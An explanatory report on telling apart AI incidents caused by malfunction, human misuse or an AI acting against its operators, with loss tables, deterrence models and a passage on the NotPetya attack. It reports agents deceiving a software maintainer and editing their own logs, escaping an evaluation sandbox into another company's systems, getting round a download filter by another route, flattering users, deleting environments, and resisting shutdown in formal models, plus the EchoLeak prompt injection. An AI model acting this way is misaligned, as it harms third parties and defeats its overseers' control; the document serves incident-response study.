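# Deciding mid-crisis whether an AI incident is an accident, misuse or deliberate adversarial action

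## The three explanations and the response each one calls for

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. Incidents are especially hard to diagnose when they involve agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's damaging actions may come from a fault, from a person using the agent to attack, or from the agent working against the people responsible for it. Each explanation calls for a different response, and responders usually have to act before they know which one is true.

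Suppose a company's billing service stops at four in the morning. The logs show that an AI agent with valid credentials deleted a database and then connected to an outside address. The engineer on call can restore the service from backup and look for the bug later in the morning, assume that someone has stolen the credentials and start looking for an intruder, or ask the model's developer to shut down every running copy.

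*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident that occurred while a team was training an agent on Alibaba's cloud. Early one morning, the cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These were attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed it was an ordinary security incident, either a badly configured outbound rule or a break-in. But the violations kept recurring, with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs, it found that the traffic, which no prompt had asked for, coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

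### Malfunction, misuse and adversarial AI action

A **malfunction** is unintended harm from a fault in an AI system, its set-up or its operation, with no attack under way. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Both accounts describe a malfunction, but they differ on where the fault lay.

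**Misuse** is harm that a person or group causes on purpose by using, hijacking or manipulating an AI system. The standard example is a hacker using a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

**Adversarial AI action** is harm from an AI system that attacks, deceives or resists people in pursuit of a goal, with no human directing it to do so. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running cyber exercises with internet access. One agent invented several identities to talk a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The goal can be ordinary. According to the institute's summary, this agent did these things to finish its task.

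These definitions draw on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the defences differ. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while mistakes have no adversary. The paper's "mistakes" category is narrower than malfunctions. It covers cases such as an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, but not a misconfigured role like Amazon's. "Misalignment" is more useful as the name of a condition, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. That condition can exist without ever producing an incident. The scheme also suits planners, who pick an adversary and then design against it, whereas a responder starts from the harm and has to work backwards.

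### Cases that fit more than one definition

Shah and colleagues warn that many real cases will mix their categories. The most common mixture comes from planted text. In EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Because the human attacker never logs in, the victim's records would show a trusted agent using its own valid permissions to send company data to a stranger. This looks like a malfunction or a rogue agent, but it is misuse. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) separates safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the AI system from outsiders, and a hijacked agent calls for both at once.

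An agent can also attack a stranger's systems to improve a test score. OpenAI's models did roughly this in July 2026, when they broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the assigned tasks. No human ordered the intrusion, so it counts as adversarial AI action. But the incident also involved faults of set-up and operation, because people had built a leaky sandbox (the computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet) and had chosen to run the models with reduced safeguards.

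Some human attacks also spread beyond the attackers' control, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017 when it moved from Ukraine to companies around the world. AI agents that copy instructions to one another could spread an attack in the same way without any malware in the usual sense. The attack on the first victim is misuse, but the harm to the fiftieth, whom nobody chose, is closer to an accident. Both need the same technical clean-up, though a government should draw different conclusions about intent.

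For cases that combine categories, Shah and colleagues suggest applying the defences from each one. This is reasonable when the defences work together, but during an incident one defence sometimes undermines another.

### Who did it, and why

Actor attribution means finding out who or what carried out the actions. Causal explanation means finding out why, whether the cause was a fault, an order or a goal of the actor's own. Proving that an agent carried out the actions doesn't rule out any of these three explanations, because the log can show identical commands whether the agent was faulty, following orders or pursuing its own goal.

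Lemieux and Abouzeid rated attribution and cause separately for AI agent incidents documented between February and September 2026. Of the sixteen rows in their table, some of which cover several incidents, thirteen have a plain "high" for attribution. Only one has a "high" for cause, and it concerns pricing experiments run by academics. Much of this gap comes from their rule that a high rating for cause required a controlled comparison or independent corroboration, which incidents outside experiments rarely offer. Attribution is probably harder for a victim in the first hour than these ratings suggest. The two researchers excluded human-directed misuse, which a victim can't yet rule out, and many of their records are developers' accounts of their own models, written with logs the victim doesn't have.

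Attribution and cause are separate findings because they require different work. Attribution is mostly a matter of matching records, such as a connection that left the firewall at the same second as a tool call. The Alibaba team could settle it from records it already had. Finding the cause means working out whether the agent would have done the same with a clearer prompt, without the planted email, or if the network had really been closed. That takes many reruns of the same model version under the same conditions because, as Microsoft points out in its guidance on AI incident response, the same prompt may produce a different result next time.

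Reading an agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, may not be enough to tell which explanation is right. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want investigators to have these traces but caution that they do not always match the reasoning that produces the action. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged that a set of intrusions by its Claude models was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards deciding they were in a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that the attribution did not change over that period.

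Full access does not guarantee that investigators will find the cause either. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, and it was clear which model was responsible. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI, with every record available, could still only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the flattery in combination.

### The stages of response

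Incident response conventionally follows five steps. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Triage is deciding how serious it is, what kind of event it is, and who has to know. Containment is stopping the harm from spreading, for example by isolating machines, revoking credentials or halting a model. Removal is getting rid of the cause, whether that is a bug, an intruder's remaining access or a set of planted instructions. Recovery is restoring the service and watching for the problem to return.

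In practice the stages overlap. Microsoft tells responders to prioritize containment over investigation but to do both at once. Its own teams aim to reduce active harm within the first hour, widen protections over the next 24 hours, and fix the source later. It also warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, so a process that waits for certainty will stall.

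Triage is the difficult stage, because the later stages depend on a classification that the evidence may not yet support. The table shows what each explanation calls for at each stage. This scheme is untested; it is reasoned from the definitions and from what Ezell and colleagues and Pustozerova and colleagues advise investigators to keep.

| Stage | Malfunction | Misuse | Adversarial AI action |
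|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: whose logs to trust | The system's own logs, read against recent changes | Logs from machines and accounts the attacker could not reach | Logs the agent could not write to, such as a firewall's; reasoning traces as leads only |
| Triage: whom to tell | The service's owner, the vendor, affected customers | The security team, the police, and the developer, who can suspend the attacker's account | The developer at once, over a channel the agent cannot read; other users of the model; government |
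| Containment: what to switch off | The faulty feature or permission | The attacker's access, stolen credentials, compromised machines | Every instance that shares the model and task, plus their outbound connections |
| Containment: what to preserve | Settings, model version, change log, inputs | Prompts, planted text, account records, reads and writes to the agent's memory | Reasoning traces, messages between agents, full tool logs, the exact model |
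| Removal | Repair or roll back | Close the way in, delete planted instructions, replace credentials | Find other copies and notes left for later runs; retrain or withdraw the model |
| Recovery | Restart after testing the fix | Restore from clean backups and watch for a return | Restart only under tighter isolation and live monitoring |

The records to preserve differ by explanation. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that records of what an agent read from and wrote to its memory can reveal tampering, that delegation records help trace where a breach began, and that messages between agents can expose behaviour that no single agent would show. A team that has settled on "malfunction" would have little reason to save any of them.

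In the European Union, who receives an incident report depends more on who built the system and what type it is than on the cause of the incident. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as do companies whose system runs on their own general-purpose model. Other providers of high-risk systems report to national market surveillance authorities.

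### Where the responses conflict

Restarting a system is the natural response to a malfunction, but it can destroy evidence of misuse or deliberate adversarial action. The technical report that OpenAI published on the Hugging Face intrusion attributes an outage in early July 2026 to agents that had compromised Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the rebuild erased a message board that the agents had been keeping there, and agents had a new one running four days later. Copying the disk and memory first would add some downtime, which is a real drawback if the fault turns out to be an ordinary malfunction. But agents often run in temporary environments that are deleted when the task ends, so the evidence may be lost unless someone copies it early.

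Watching quietly creates the opposite problem. Security teams sometimes leave a human intruder alone for a while to learn which accounts and machines the intruder controls, then shut them all off at once. Acting too soon alerts the intruder, who can then go silent and return by a route the team hasn't found. But waiting works only if the intruder moves at roughly the team's pace. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an agent system that spread through several internal clusters over one weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), adds that containment may not work at all once an AI system has gained significant control over resources. With an autonomous system, what a team learns from an extra day of observation may already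 be out of date.

Shutting down every copy of a model may be the cautious choice if the model itself is the adversary. If one customer is misusing it, a shutdown cuts off all the others and warns the culprit. It also reaches only the copies that somebody controls. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attacker was running a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and no developer can switch off. Defenders may also need the model. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

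Publicly accusing someone can make the best evidence harder to get. If a victim blames a foreign state or an AI company by name, the accused will respond through lawyers, and the prompts and traces that could show what happened are on the accused party's servers. Hugging Face published what it had seen on 16 July without naming anyone, and OpenAI connected the activity to its own models four days later. It is unclear whether an accusation would have delayed that finding, but the accusation would very likely have been wrong.

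Responders who follow Microsoft's rule to contain first still have to judge the cause, because containment requires different steps for an accident, misuse and adversarial action. Some steps are safe whichever explanation proves true, such as revoking exposed credentials and copying logs to a separate machine. For other steps, responders have to weigh how likely each explanation is against the harm a wrong guess would do, which is the expected-loss reasoning of decision theory.

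### What each party can see in the first hours

The victim sees only the effects of an incident. Hugging Face could see the commands, the stolen credentials and the path through its clusters, and it could tell from the speed and volume of the activity that an autonomous agent framework was at work. It did not know which model powered the agents, let alone what anyone had asked them to do. Even the effects can be unclear, and part of the analysis went into separating real damage from decoy activity.

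The developer is the only party likely to hold the prompts, reasoning traces and model version, if it was monitoring and kept the records. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion ran without monitoring of the models' reasoning. Privacy commitments further reduce what developers keep. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months in the cases it covers, but Pustozerova and colleagues think that may still be too short to catch an attacker who plants instructions gradually. The developer's logs may also show a model sending commands to an address without showing whose systems were there or what broke, which the victim can see more clearly.

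Governments mostly see what others report. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited outside checks, and that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Even a government that is the target may learn of an incident from the developer, as with the disclosure reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders sometimes find incidents first. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, searched the records of a public web-scanning service and found that an agent had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare for a security hole, minutes after a filter blocked it from downloading a dataset. The probe failed, and the agent then fetched the same public file from the agency's pre-production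 server.

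## Decision theory for acting before the cause is known

In the billing service example, where an agent deleted a database, the engineer on call can restart the service from backup, evict a suspected intruder, or have every copy of the model halted. In decision theory, these options form a loss table, with a row for each action, a column for each possible cause, and a number in each cell for how bad the result would be. The engineer multiplies each loss by the probability of its cause, adds up each row to get that action's expected loss, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

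The numbers in this table are invented.

| Action | Malfunction (70%) | Misuse (25%) | Adversarial AI action (5%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 1 | 20 | 200 | 15.7 |
| Evict an intruder | 5 | 3 | 80 | 8.25 |
| Halt every copy | 15 | 12 | 10 | 14.0 |

Restarting does almost no harm if the cause is a bug, but it gives a working system back to an intruder or to an agent working against its operators. Evicting a suspected intruder wastes some hours if nobody broke in, and if the agent is the adversary, it leaves other copies of it running. Halting causes a serious loss of service whatever the cause, but the outcome is never terrible.

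The expected loss from restarting is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 15.7. Evicting has a lower expected loss, 8.25, even though a malfunction is by far the most likely cause and restarting is the best response to a malfunction. A cause with a 5% probability contributes 10 of the 15.7. With these numbers, a responder who responds only to the most probable cause would nearly double the expected loss.

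### Thresholds and clues

Suppose the probability p of adversarial AI action rises while the ratio of malfunction to misuse stays fixed. Halting leads to a loss about 9.7 higher than evicting, on average, if the agent is not the adversary, and 70 lower if it is. The expected losses are equal when 9.7 × (1 − p) = 70 × p, which gives p of about 12%. Above that, the responder should halt even if the cause is probably something else.

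The weight of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue is if an explanation is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the responder multiplies the odds of the explanation by that ratio. Suppose the probability of adversarial AI action starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The logs then show the agent editing its own activity record, which is four times more likely under adversarial AI action than otherwise. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. The expected loss is now 17.6 for evicting and 13.5 for halting, so the choice changes from evicting to halting. Any clue with a ratio above about 2.6 would have changed the choice in this example.

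A hostile agent can weaken the clue by leaving the kind of mess that a buggy one leaves, which might lower the ratio to 1.5. The probability then reaches only about 7%, and evicting is still better by 10.0 to 13.9. Ratios estimated from past incidents are unreliable against an agent that is hiding, because most of the agents in those incidents may not have been hiding. Evidence that the agent couldn't write to, such as a firewall log, should stay more reliable.

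### What waiting is worth

A responder who knew the true cause before acting would restart for a malfunction, evict for misuse and halt for adversarial AI action. The expected loss would be 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.95, compared with 8.25 for evicting without knowing the cause. The difference, 6.3, is the expected value of perfect information, and no investigation can be worth more than that. Malfunctions account for 2.8 of it, because the responder would otherwise have evicted unnecessarily, and the rare adversarial case accounts for 3.5. Misuse contributes nothing, because the responder would have evicted anyway.

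This limits how long it is worth waiting to learn the cause. If each hour without action adds 1 to the expected loss, no one should wait more than 6.3 hours, even for an answer that is certain to be correct. If each hour adds 3, the limit is about two hours.

Real tests are worth much less. Suppose the edited activity record turns up in 80% of adversarial cases and 20% of all others. A responder who looks for it, halts if it is there and evicts if it isn't has an expected loss of 7.3. Looking is worth 0.95, or slightly under an hour at the slower rate. If imitation cuts the 80% to 30%, looking is worth nothing, because the responder would evict either way. So before spending an hour on a test, a team should ask which result would change its response.

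*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) addresses the same problem in emergency medicine. Its program, Protos, estimated the probability of an illness in successive steps. Before each step, it compared the benefit of a more precise estimate with the harm of treating the patient later. In one simulated case, the choice was whether to give dangerous ventilation therapy for a breathing problem that might be severe or minor. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds. By then, even the highest probability of a severe problem consistent with its calculations was too low to justify treatment, so more computing could not have changed the recommendation.

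They also show that the threshold itself moves. As late treatment does less good, the doctor needs a higher probability of illness to justify it. In the billing example, suppose that delay lets a hostile agent copy itself elsewhere, so that the loss from halting it rises from 10 to 45 while the rest of the table stays put. The threshold for halting goes from about 12% to about 22%. A team that waits for stronger evidence may find that it now needs stronger evidence still. (In practice the loss from merely evicting would probably grow too, which pulls the threshold back down.)

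The pattern of harm from delay matters as well as the amount. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where harm grows steadily with delay, from a deadline, where delay does little harm until a certain moment and then a great deal. An agent spreading from one cluster to the next creates urgency, while the deletion of an agent's temporary environment sets a deadline.

### When the probabilities are guesses

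The 5% is the least certain number in the table. The record of agents acting against their operators is short, so even a careful estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and tripling 5% would cross the 12% line.

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. The regret of an action under a given cause is its loss minus the smallest loss available under that cause. Across the three causes, restarting has regrets of 0, 17 and 190, evicting has 4, 0 and 70, and halting has 14, 9 and 0. Halting is therefore the choice under this rule, because its largest regret is 14, compared with 70 for evicting and 190 for restarting.

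The two rules give different weight to the regret of 70 from evicting when the AI is acting adversarially. Expected loss multiplies it by the 5% chance of that cause, which adds 3.5 to the case against evicting. Halting's regret of 14 after a malfunction is multiplied by 70%, which adds 9.8 to the case against halting. Minimax regret counts the 70 in full, and would do so even if the chance of adversarial AI action were one in a million. That is a serious fault in a rule for everyday use, because a team that followed it would halt every copy of the model at each unexplained outage.

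Minimax regret still requires guesswork because it depends more heavily on the estimated losses. The rule would have favoured evicting if the loss from evicting in the adversarial case had been below 24 instead of 80. A range of probabilities is often more useful. In this table, evicting has the lowest expected loss when the probability of adversarial action is between 0 and 12%, so a team that is confident the probability is between 1% and 10% doesn't need to agree on an exact figure. Horvitz and Rutledge call an action dominant when it is best across the whole range that the evidence allows. Minimax regret is easiest to defend when the range extends to both sides of the 12% threshold and there is no time to narrow it.

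### Irreversible and no-regret actions

The table treats each action as final, but some can be reversed. Much of the loss from halting comes from how long the service stays off, so an operator who can resume service quickly can justify halting it on weaker suspicion. If the team could lift the halt as soon as the evidence came in, and this halved the losses under malfunction and misuse to 7.5 and 6, the expected loss of halting would fall from 14.0 to 7.25. Halting would then be better than evicting with the probability of adversarial AI action still at 5%.

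An irreversible action removes that flexibility. Wiping a server, deleting a model or publicly naming a culprit can destroy the means of finding out what happened, and the value of that lost information should be counted against the action. In the example, it could be as much as 6.3 if the evidence would have identified the cause in time to be useful. Caution about irreversible harm can also favour acting now. If the agent is copying secrets to an outside server, waiting allows a leak that can't be undone.

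A no-regret action is a step worth taking whichever explanation turns out to be true. Adding it to any row of the table raises no loss and lowers at least one, so the responder can take it without assigning probabilities. Copying logs to a separate machine is very close to a no-regret action.

Few steps pass the strict test. Suppose that copying a server's disk and memory before a restart adds 0.5 in downtime losses whatever the cause of the incident, and prevents losses of 0 after a malfunction, 2 under misuse and 20 under adversarial AI action. Copying fails the test because it leaves the team worse off after a malfunction. Its expected gain is still 1.0, so the team should do it, but that conclusion depends on the probabilities of the three causes. Whether a step passes also depends on which options it is compared with. Revoking exposed credentials may pass against the three rows above,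 but it fails if a fourth row is added for watching an intruder quietly, because revoking the credentials alerts the intruder.

### When attackers anticipate the response

This section has so far treated the cause as a matter of chance, but human attackers decide whether to strike partly by guessing whom the victim will blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation with several potential attackers and one defender.

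In one model of attribution, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender doesn't see whether anyone attacked or who did, only a signal whose probability depends on both. The signal can lead to a false alarm, where nobody attacked but something such as a malfunction looks like an attack. It can also lead to a detection failure, where the defender misses a real attack, or a misidentification, where the signal points to the wrong attacker.

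An attacker gains *x* from striking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses *K* from an attack. It recovers *y*, between 0 and 1, by retaliating against the guilty party, but retaliating against an innocent one yields *y* − 1, a net loss. *K* is larger than *y*, so the defender would always rather not be attacked. The attackers know how reliable the signals are.

The defender's best policy is to retaliate when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*, a threshold like the one in the loss table. If *y* is 0.25, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. The attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation, so an attacker that would be blamed anyway has little to lose by striking.

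The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more as well. The defender suspects the aggressive attacker more after any given alarm and everyone else less, so the others face less retaliation. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot deter its adversaries one at a time, because each one's attacks can be blamed on the others. The escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often attackers strike relative to one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would become less suspect, and the model has exactly one equilibrium.

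Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence in this model. Reducing false alarms always does, and so does detecting more attacks whose culprits are clearly identifiable. Missing an attack is also better for deterrence than blaming the wrong party for it. But two kinds of improvement can backfire.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who launched them. In a worked example with two attackers, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. It misses a third of the first attacker's strikes, and one of its signals can come only from the second attacker. The first attacker strikes at 80% of its opportunities and the second at 50%. Then the defender learns to catch every strike by the first attacker, but the newly caught strikes produce the same signal that used to identify the second. Because that signal no longer shows which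 attacker struck, the defender stops acting on it. The second attacker then strikes freely, which makes the defender's other signal ambiguous too. In the new equilibrium, the defender never retaliates and both attackers strike at every opportunity.

Chasing certainty can also backfire. Suppose a defender discovers a snippet of code that only one attacker uses. Finding it proves guilt, but an alarm without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender grows reluctant to act. In the paper's example, this reluctance raises the probability of attack from a quarter to a third. Something similar might happen if developers began to tag their AI agents' traffic. The tag would settle some cases, but its absence could make responders too relaxed about the rest.

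In the model, an attacker that can pose as others prefers to pose as whoever is most aggressive, easiest to detect and identify, and easiest to copy, because a signal pointing to such a party is readily believed.

Committing to a policy in advance strengthens deterrence because every attacker then strikes less often, but the best policy can involve less retaliation after an ambiguous signal. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either an ambiguous or a strong signal, and the attacker always strikes. The best commitment is to ignore the ambiguous signal and retaliate three times in four after the strong one, so that only a highly motivated attacker strikes. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. On this basis, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019)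 advises the United States to retaliate hard when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

### When to blame

A victim can retaliate only if it has a way to hurt the culprit. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that it has one. In the paper's model, one player decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. It might be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack convincingly, or because the victim has no suitable response. The victim either knows which type it faces or has to guess.

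A victim who has to guess whether an attacker is vulnerable to blame does better to accuse than to stay silent when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*). Here *C* is the loss from blaming an attacker whom blame cannot hurt, *g* is the gain from blaming one whom it can, and *n* is the loss from staying silent. With the invented values *C* = 6, *g* = 2 and *n* = 1, the victim needs to be more than 62.5% confident that the attacker is vulnerable. If public outcry raises *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 25%, and the victim will accuse on much weaker evidence.

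A vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim holds back if it would lose more from being blamed than it would gain from attacking. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim is at attribution. Edwards and colleagues conclude that tolerating the attack can then be rational even for a victim who knows who did it. They found, to their surprise, that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution. Attackers are deterred instead by a smaller gain from attacking or a larger loss from blame. They do see one benefit when both sides improve their attribution together, because a player who can't tell whom to blame is an easy target and may strike first.

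An accident can also set off a conflict in this model. If the victim is confident enough to blame a rival for the accident, the rival has to decide whether to retaliate. Two parties who had been at peace could end up fighting over something neither of them did. A malfunctioning agent that enters another country's network would be a good example.

### Attribution as a matter of degree

In both models the defender works with a probability of guilt, or something close to it. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) drew on interviews and group discussions with investigators to describe how people reach such a judgement. They treat attribution as a matter of degree rather than simply solved or unsolved. Investigators try to establish how the intrusion happened (the technical level), what kind of attack it was (the operational level), and who was responsible and why (the strategic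 level). Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic one. Forensic traces may show how an intruder got in, but the motive is a hypothesis that has to be tested against other evidence.

They think the quality of an attribution depends on the time available, the investigators' resources and the adversary's skill. All three are likely to be unfavourable in the first hours of an AI incident, at least for a victim without the developer's logs. They also warn that investigators find what they expect to find. In their hypothetical example, Saudi officials discover that local Shia activists carried out a cyberattack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. A team that expects rogue agents could similarly mistake a misconfigured permission for rogue behaviour.

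Rid and Buchanan would probably object to the loss table at the start of this section. They argue that no routine can calculate or quantify attribution, and that mathematical abstraction can hide a lack of insight. Their example of false precision is an earlier model of cyber conflict by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev. Axelrod later co-wrote the paper on blame, in which Edwards and colleagues concede part of this point. They say that policymakers would struggle to put values on the model's parameters and that the model isn't meant to recommend specific policies. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of such models, found that they always gave at least partial guidance but often fell short of a complete solution.

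The objection is a good one against the 5% and the 200. It has less force against the threshold, because a team may well be able to say whether the chance of adversarial AI action is above or below one in eight, even though nobody can say whether it is 5% or 7%. Rid and Buchanan recommend that analysts express their findings in words of estimative probability, the graded vocabulary of intelligence reports. Such words need care here, because "unlikely" could describe both a 5% chance and a 20% chance, which call for different actions in the billing example.

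### An adversary that no one can threaten

Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) says that a rogue AI system would have different motivations from human adversaries and might be impossible to deter or threaten. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that because AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them.

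*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) gives a simple model of a coalition facing one adversary. In this model, an attack is worthwhile for the adversary whenever the probability of retaliation is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of the attack and *C* the loss that retaliation would impose. If *C* is nine times *B*, a retaliation probability of 10% is enough to deter. If *C* is a tenth of *B*, the defender needs about 91%, and as *C* approaches zero the required probability approaches 100%. This limiting case is the invulnerable attacker of the blame model. The formula assumes that the agent would gain from an attack, but many agents would not, so being impossible to deter does not make an agent hostile.

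Shutdown is one candidate for *C*. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned agent that humans may switch off. It finds that for almost all goals the agent's best strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown, and that a sufficiently far-sighted agent confronts the humans first. A threat of shutdown could then provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Designing agents to care about punishment carries the same danger, since *Governing AI Agents* notes that an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that such arguments, both informal and formal, need substantial extra assumptions and evidence to support fears of catastrophe. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model would resist. In the meantime, a responder loses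 little by halting a suspect agent without announcing it first.

The deterrence models' account of the defender applies better to AI incidents than their account of the attacker. Baliga and colleagues count disrupting an ongoing attack among the benefits of retaliation, and halting a model does that even if it deters no one. The decision is then about containment, which the loss table covers.

Their result about suspicion may matter even more when an AI system is among the suspects. An attacker that retaliation cannot hurt strikes whenever it would gain from it, and in the model one attacker's aggression makes all the others more aggressive. If victims come to believe that rogue agents cause many incidents, human attackers will face less suspicion for their own. They could also pass off their attacks as the work of a rogue agent, since a person attacking through an agent leaves much the same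 traces as an agent acting alone. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from the model if human attackers think as the model assumes.

Edwards and colleagues offer two ways to restore some deterrence. One is to reduce what the attacker gains. If evaluators void any test score that an agent raises by breaking into another company's systems, the agent gains nothing from the break-in, though this will change its behaviour only if its training or instructions reflect the rule. The other is to blame whoever controls the attacker. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable, because Hamas governed the territory and could restrain the group. Hamas had something to lose, and Edwards and colleagues report that it usually did restrain Islamic Jihad.

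AI developers and operators also have something to lose, so threatening them can work even when threatening the model can't. Such threats fail when nobody controls the model, as with an open-weight model running on a stolen server. They may also discourage disclosure, because a developer that expects punishment for every rogue agent has a reason to keep quiet about one that the victim hasn't traced back to it.

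## Cyber incidents that were first misread

Responders to the cyber incidents below often had to decide whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a hostile state before they had the evidence. None of the incidents involved an AI agent, but the possible explanations were much the same as for an AI incident. Court rulings, declassified records and detailed forensic reports document some of the responders' wrong guesses.

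The best-documented case is NotPetya, malware that spread around the world on 27 June 2017. Most responders first took it for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data and demands money for the key. Western governments later concluded that it was sabotage by Russian military intelligence.

### How NotPetya got in and spread

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to send tax and financial data to the government. Cisco Talos, a security research group, says 80% of Ukrainian businesses use it. ESET (2017), a security firm, examined the program's 2017 updates and found a backdoor, hidden code that let outsiders run commands on customers' computers, in the updates dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have built the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code.

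The backdoor was hard to notice because it sent data only to M.E.Doc's own update server, hidden in the cookies of routine update checks. The data included passwords for email and proxy servers and each customer's EDRPOU number. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has its own EDRPOU number, so the attackers could tell exactly whose network they had reached.

M.E.Doc gave Cisco Talos access to its logs, where the researchers found that on the morning of 27 June someone had logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials, taken full control of the update server and redirected its traffic to an outside machine. The redirection ran from 09:11 to 12:31 UTC, and the researchers saw no newly infected organisation outside those hours. The attackers then restored the original settings, and that evening someone wiped the outside machine.

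Once inside a network, the malware could spread without further instructions, and Microsoft found that it needed only one infected computer to start. It stole login details from that computer, scanned for others nearby, and used the logins with ordinary Windows administration tools to run copies of itself on those computers. It also carried two exploits for flaws that Microsoft had patched in March. The patch blocked only the exploits, so the malware could still use a stolen password to infect a fully updated computer.

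The NotPetya malware entered the drug company Merck's network through a server in its Ukrainian office. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), it infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000.

### Why it looked like ransomware, and what showed otherwise

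Victims saw a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The malware shared code with Petya, criminal ransomware from 2016, and Microsoft's first analysis called it a new variant of Petya. *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017), published the same day by the security firm Kaspersky, described a new wave of ransomware attacks. This was a sensible first guess, since WannaCry, a ransomware worm that used one of the same exploits, had struck the month before.

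The comparison with WannaCry may also have contributed to a second error, the early reports that NotPetya arrived by email. Early reports about WannaCry had said the same. Cisco Talos thinks the error likely arose because some of the first infected machines also had Lokibot, unrelated malware that showed signs of having come by email.

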